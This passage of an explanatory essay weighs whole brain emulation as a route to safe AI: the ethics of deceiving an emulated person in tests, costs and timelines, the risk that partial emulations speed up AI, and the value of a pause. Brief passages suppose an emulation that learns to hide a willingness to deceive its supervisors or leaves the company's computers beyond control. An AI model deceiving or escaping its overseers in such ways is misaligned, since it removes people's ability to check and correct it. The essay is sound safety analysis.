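Bradley and Saad add that the company would have to show it wasn't wronging Emma in some other way. Her history is so strange that she might be capable of kinds of suffering that people can't imagine.

Emulations are a hard case because they could be both dangerous and entitled to moral consideration. An emulation of a capable person might do great damage, so a company would have reason to control it. But the emulation would also share much of the causal organisation of brains that we know are conscious, so the company couldn't be certain that it was unconscious and control it however it liked.

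Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50% probability to Emma being conscious and having moral interests. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% probability to her interests being comparable to a human's. In one stage of their story, Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in just under two years. Even at a 1% probability, mistreating her for that long is equivalent in expectation to mistreating a person for 100,000 years.

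The story's scale depends on very powerful computers. At five times human speed, 10 million years of experience in two years would require about a million copies running at once, and early emulations would be far too expensive to run in such numbers. Bradley and Saad say that Emma's case isn't a forecast, and a company could wrong someone with fewer copies.

They consider several ways the company might defend itself. It could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall, but that would not excuse wronging her, just as a colleague who punches you in the nose still wrongs you even if she once helped you get a pay rise. Pleasure for a later copy does nothing for a copy the company has already deleted. The company could also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned like this, they would create the race they feared.

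The company might be able to make Emma want to be treated this way, but only through the very process that needs justifying. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that is built to dive into the sun for science and joyfully approves of its mission. Bradley and Saad find even this case morally doubtful, and Emma's makers could not install such values at the start. Any consent the process produced would come too late to justify it, and Emma could hardly give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving her.

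This objection about consent is less serious for a faithful emulation of Iris, because she could agree to the tests before her scan. Volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes agree that researchers may deceive them without saying when. But those volunteers can usually leave, and the company's safety rules would not let the emulation do so. It is also unclear whether Iris could consent for a thousand copies, especially if some later changed their minds.

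Bradley and Saad suggest a global moratorium on emulations and deep learning systems more advanced than today's best models until there is an adequate plan for both alignment and ethical treatment. They admit that this may be unrealistic, and tentatively propose four other policies:

- **Targeted bans.** Governments could prohibit designs with the main signs of consciousness, designs with dangerous capabilities, or only those with both. A ban on signs of consciousness would probably rule out human emulations altogether.
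- **Research funding.** Better evidence about consciousness, moral interests and safety might show that some systems don't need alignment or can't be wronged.
- **Taxes.** A government could score a system's signs of moral standing and how badly its users would be treating it if it had that standing, then multiply the two scores to set the tax. An emulation would score highly on the first, so its owner could reduce the tax mainly by treating it better.
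- **Legal protection.** Laws could protect systems that merit moral consideration, which would also discourage companies from creating them.

The last two policies might also make emulations safer, since an emulation that discovered it had been deceived for years would have a reason to stop cooperating, however trustworthy Iris had been. But some protections would remove safeguards. If the law gave the emulation privacy, nobody could monitor all its thoughts, and if it could leave the company's computers, there would be no sure way to stop it.

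### Which is easier to inspect and correct

Schons, writing in Asimov Press about the value of emulations for research, credits them with combining "the manipulability of computational models with the biological realism" of nervous systems. Only the biological realism would distinguish an emulation from other AI, because a trained AI system is also software that technicians can save, restart and examine down to every number inside it.

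Biological realism could make an emulation easier to inspect. If neuroscientists had found patterns of brain activity that accompany fear or deception in human volunteers, they could look for the same patterns in the emulation. Its familiar psychology would also make its testimony easier to interpret than that of a system with an unfamiliar design. People could also correct it as they correct each other, by giving it a good argument.

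The memo nevertheless argues that we can see much more inside a large language model than inside an emulation, and that developers will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing language models. Developers know exactly how a model's parts interact because they chose the design, whereas an emulation's builders might have copied mechanisms they did not understand. This is an advantage, but a developer can know every number in a model without knowing what the model will try to do.

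Testing an emulation would also be expensive. At $40,000 an hour, a thousand one-hour interviews with fresh copies would cost $40 million in real time, or $8 million if everything ran at five times human speed. The same number of interviews with a language model would cost at most a few thousand dollars. A fault that appeared in one interview out of 10,000 would therefore be much easier to find in the language model.

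An emulation would also be harder to correct than a language model. Developers can change a language model by training it further, using methods similar to those that produced it. To remove a bad habit from Iris's emulation, engineers would have to work out which of its trillions of synapses to alter without damaging anything else, or put it through experiences that changed its mind. If the habit was a willingness to deceive its supervisors, it might only learn from a good argument how to hide the habit better.

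For now, a trained AI system would be easier to inspect and correct, while an emulation might be easier to predict before anyone inspected it. Moral limits make an emulation even harder to inspect, because it may be wrong to run the tests that would show whether it could be trusted. A company that respected those limits would have to rely much more on Iris's record and on what the emulation chose to tell it.

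## Whether emulation could arrive in time, and what partial emulations would do

Suppose Iris is 40 in 2026 and hopes an emulation of her will help make advanced AI safe. On Max Schons's optimistic estimate in Asimov Press, the first emulation of a human brain could be running when she is in her early sixties. If it takes as long as his margin of error allows, she would be over 100. Some forecasters, however, expect very capable AI within a few years.

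The Foresight Institute reports that shorter forecasts for human-level AI have led some people to ask whether emulation could be developed faster. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but he is now less certain it would help because AI has developed so fast.

### Dates and prices

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years for around $100 million. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse model could take ten more years and the human one 20 to 50 more.

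These dates are for a generic brain, because Schons expects builders to combine data from many individuals. The first human emulation therefore wouldn't know Iris's storeroom code. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds that Schons still seems to assume fixed synapses, so an emulation of Iris that could learn would presumably come even later.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But mammals' neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons puts the cost of proofreading a single rodent neuron at about $1,000. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human, which is 100,000 times less than proofreading a rodent neuron costs now.

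Software may provide much of that reduction. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that the human proofreading needed to map a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons says that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower the cost to between $90 million and $260 million.

Imaging a human brain would still be an enormous job. The memo measures it in microscope-years, each equal to one microscope running continuously for a year.

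| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed already demonstrated | 900,000 | No estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The $4 billion figure depends on equipment that nobody has yet put together. The faster microscopes exist, but their images aren't yet sharp enough to trace every neuron. To finish in a year, a project would need 16,000 of these microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers to prepare 1.2 million blocks of tissue.

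The AI system Claude helped produce the memo's detailed costings, and at least one is wrong. A one-millimetre cube of brain that swells to 16 times its width is 1.6 centimetres across, not 16, so the laboratory would be handling about 27 litres of swollen tissue at a time, not 27,000. The error makes the project look harder than it is, but it is also a reason to treat the other figures as rough.

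Finding the update rules would cost extra. According to the memo, experiments on neurons grown in dishes would cost about $100 million for a million measurements, or $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million.

### How soon advanced AI might arrive

AI forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much broader milestone, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2050, assuming it does so before 2100.

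The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap with the dates for emulation. That is too strong if the slower forecasters are right, since their date of 2050 is slightly later than Schons's date for a human emulation. But comparing those dates is too favorable to emulation, because AI could transform research and become dangerous well before it beat leading professionals at everything. Schons's date is also optimistic, and an emulation built by then may not be a copy of any particular person.

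### Why human-level AI would not finish the job overnight

Human-level AI could do much of the remaining work, such as tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing simulation software. But the memo argues that emulation would still take roughly another year or more, because AI can't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue as quickly as it can think.

Researchers would first work out the update rules. Neurons grown for the experiments take one to three months to mature. Researchers would need at least one batch to derive the rules and probably another to check them, so this step would take three to 12 months. They would then scan a mouse, build an emulation and compare its behaviour with the original animal's, which would take two to four months if few attempts failed. Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain would take another two to four months.

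Each step depends on the one before, because a mistake in the human scan would be permanent. If technicians found afterwards that they should have labelled another protein, Iris's brain would already be gone. Together the steps take seven to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than 12 months as a more realistic one. Testing the method on monkeys first would add time.

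More money would speed up only some of this work. Four times as many microscopes could do a year's imaging in three months, but preparing the tissue would still take several weeks. Detailed computer simulations of synapses might replace many of the experiments on living cells, but with current methods one simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Researchers would also still want to check the results against real neurons.

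Checking that Iris's emulation stayed like her would take weeks more, and if the emulation failed the check, the builders would have to correct the update rules and start again.

The estimate of a year could be wrong in either direction. An AI system might find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, although according to the memo this is doubtful, because any method has to extract several petabytes of information from tissue without losing the fine detail. Emulation could also take longer, because the schedule assumes that somebody has already decided to spend around $10 billion, that factories can produce tens of thousands of microscopes, and that a volunteer is ready to die. Even a year could be too long if AI systems were improving themselves in the meantime.

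### What other people could do with half an emulation

Researchers would learn a lot about the brain before they could emulate a whole person, and AI developers could use that knowledge. This is the main objection in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*.

To emulate Iris properly, researchers would have to find the rules by which her synapses stored the storeroom code and kept it for a year. An AI company could then try building the same rules into a system that was otherwise nothing like her, without needing her memories or whatever makes her a kind person.

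In this objection, a partial brain emulation is a model of this sort, which doesn't have to speak or behave like a person. An accurate model of how one neuron changes over several days would count. Some mechanisms are much easier to study than others, so researchers will probably understand a few of them years before the rest. An emulation of Iris needs nearly all of them, including those behind her compassion, while an AI developer might benefit from just one. If so, emulation research could be harmful for most of its history and helpful only at the end.

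Supporters might try to avoid this by keeping the project secret, but that would be difficult for a programme that employed thousands of people for many years. They might also try to copy the brain without decoding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped. But they would still have to test their methods on small pieces of brain, and a technique that can copy a whole cortex can also copy part of one.

A third possibility is to leave out long-term learning. According to the objection, such an emulation would soon stop behaving like a person and might be about as useful as a language model. This is a good argument against using such emulations as researchers, but a weaker one against using them only to judge plans. Even according to the post, an emulation without learning might be useful and fairly easy to build.

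There is demand for discoveries about how the brain works. According to the post, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's "core algorithm". But the post also concedes that little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. It attributes this to neuroscientists not having got very far yet, which may be true, but it means there is no clear past example of the danger.

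### Mapping connections without finding the learning rules

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mostly agrees with the objection as applied to projects to emulate a whole person, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's connections. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that this mapping would do more for safety than for AI's abilities.

Byrnes thinks that the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, contain many specialised circuits for innate drives such as hunger and the desire for company. If AI developers copied the learning algorithms first, he argues, they would have a powerful learner but would not know how to make it care about anyone. He therefore wants neuroscientists to understand the drives first.

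Byrnes thinks a connectome would help much more with the drives. A map of Iris's cortex would mostly record the results of her learning, such as the connections that store what she knows about France, and would reveal little about how she learned it. Similarly, studying a finished AI model's numbers would reveal only indirectly how its developers trained it. Neuroscientists have also already published a huge amount about the structure of the cortex, so Byrnes expects further maps to add little to what AI developers could find out anyway.

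In the deeper regions, by contrast, each circuit has to be studied separately. Byrnes estimates in the comments on the net-harm post that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A connectome could help researchers decide where to look for the circuit that produces compassion, but it wouldn't reveal which circuit that is.

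Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps of mammal cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They argue that knowing how those circuits work could help developers design better rewards for AI systems, instead of relying on people to approve or reject a system's answers. A partial model of the brain might therefore help with alignment long before anyone could emulate Iris.

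The objector replies that AI safety researchers have often promised a large gain in safety for a small gain in AI's abilities, with bad results, and that funders have been poor at telling which promises to believe. Byrnes answers that people should judge each case on its merits, just as they shouldn't dismiss every warning of disaster because earlier ones were wrong. He is right, but his case depends on a disputed theory of the brain. If the cortex has many specialised learning circuits, its connections might reveal more about learning than he expects.

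His argument also gives little support to whole-brain emulation. A connectome is safer if it omits the learning rules, but that omission leaves builders with more work to do before an emulation could learn. Byrnes thinks they would have to understand the brain's algorithms before they could finish, and that someone would then probably build a brain-like AI first. He uses *Pong*, a video game from 1972, to illustrate how much computing power it can take to copy something without understanding it. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the game in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine.

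Byrnes thinks that emulation and brain-like AI might arrive at nearly the same time if neuroscientists already had a complete human connectome when they worked out those algorithms. Emulation could still arrive years later, because an AI developer could replace a missing mechanism with anything that worked, while Iris's builders would need one that worked with her existing memories.

### Why $100 million might speed up AI by only a day

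The memo offers a different reply to the objection, which is that emulation research would hardly speed up AI at all. It estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about 0.8 days. The calculation multiplies two fractions:

days gained = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the investment as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience spending).

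The central values are 3% and 7%, so the result is 365 × 0.03 × 0.07, or about 0.8. This doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. If human-level AI is twice as far away, $100 million is half as large a share of the neuroscience done before then, but neuroscience has twice as much AI progress to speed up.

The 3% estimate is based mostly on the history of AI. The memo lists major advances in the field and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and a type of network used to recognise images. Neuroscience had little or nothing to do with most later advances, including the design behind today's language models. The memo gives zero as the most likely value but uses 3% as an average to allow for the chance that the true value is larger.

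The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions. The first alternative uses a spending figure from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, well below the $1 billion to $2 billion used in the memo's estimate.

| Assumption | Expected speed-up of AI from $100 million |
|---|---|
| The memo's central values | 0.8 days |
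| Relevant neuroscience spending is $0.5 billion a year | 2.2 days |
| The memo's high values, 10% for both fractions | 4 days |
| The project has a 1% chance of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years | 18 days |

The last row isn't in the memo, but it is closest to what critics fear. The formula treats emulation work as average neuroscience research, whereas critics worry about it because emulation researchers look directly for the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. A small average effect can also reflect a small chance of a very large one. A 0.2% chance of bringing AI forward by five years averages out to about four days, the memo's high estimate.

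The formula gives a much larger effect for a project that might succeed. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, $10 billion would speed up AI by about 80 days on the central values and by a year on the high ones. These figures are probably too high, because much of the money would go on microscopes and laboratory workers. The estimate of one day is a reason not to worry much about a modest grant, but it doesn't show that a full programme would be harmless.

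### A pause long enough for emulation to catch up

If human-level AI comes first, is much cheaper to run and keeps improving, an emulation of Iris would have little to contribute. The memo therefore considers how emulation could be useful if governments recognised the danger and stopped further AI development. Emulation could then catch up if the pause lasted long enough.

Suppose a pause begins once AI can do most of the work of emulation, and builders need another T months to finish. If the pause has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts T months is about e^(−hT).

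Now suppose that earlier investment lets the builders finish Δ months sooner. This makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months. If it collapsed earlier, the emulation would be too late anyway, and if it lasted longer, the emulation would have been in time without the extra money. When Δ is small, the chance that the investment matters is approximately

Δ × h × e^(−hT).

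This chance is largest when h = 1/T, so that the average pause lasts as long as the work, and it then equals Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would save about 0.3 months, because AI would soon redo most of the research it paid for. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Chance that finishing 0.3 months sooner matters |
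|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |

Since nobody knows how stable a pause would be, the memo uses 0.3% instead of the maximum. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if they are, a 10% chance that governments could agree on a pause. It also assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these figures imply that $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

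Most of those inputs are guesses. Someone who thought that emulations were 50% likely to be useful would get an answer five times as large. The calculation is more informative about where to put effort. If the average pause lasted 24 months instead of 12, the chance of its surviving for a year would rise from 37% to 61%. That is an improvement of 24 percentage points, compared with less than one from speeding up the emulation. **Anyone who wants emulation to arrive in time should therefore care much more about the length of the pause than about a small head start.**

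Assuming a constant risk of collapse is also a simplification. A treaty might be most fragile in its first weeks, or it might weaken as more countries became able to break it. If governments agreed on a fixed pause of exactly a year, finishing a week sooner would matter only if the work would otherwise have finished just after the pause ended.

The timing of the pause matters even more, because the 12-month estimate assumes that builders already have human-level AI to help them. If governments stopped AI development today, emulation would have to proceed without that help, and might take until the late 2040s on Schons's optimistic estimate. A pause that lasts 12 months on average would have less than a one in a billion chance of lasting that long. Emulation research would also continue during the pause and, if the objection about partial emulations is right, could produce the discoveries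 that the pause was meant to delay.

Those who called for slowing AI in September 2026 asked for much less than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. One company's pause doesn't stop its competitors, and slower AI progress would help emulation only if it gave those building emulations the extra months or decades they needed.
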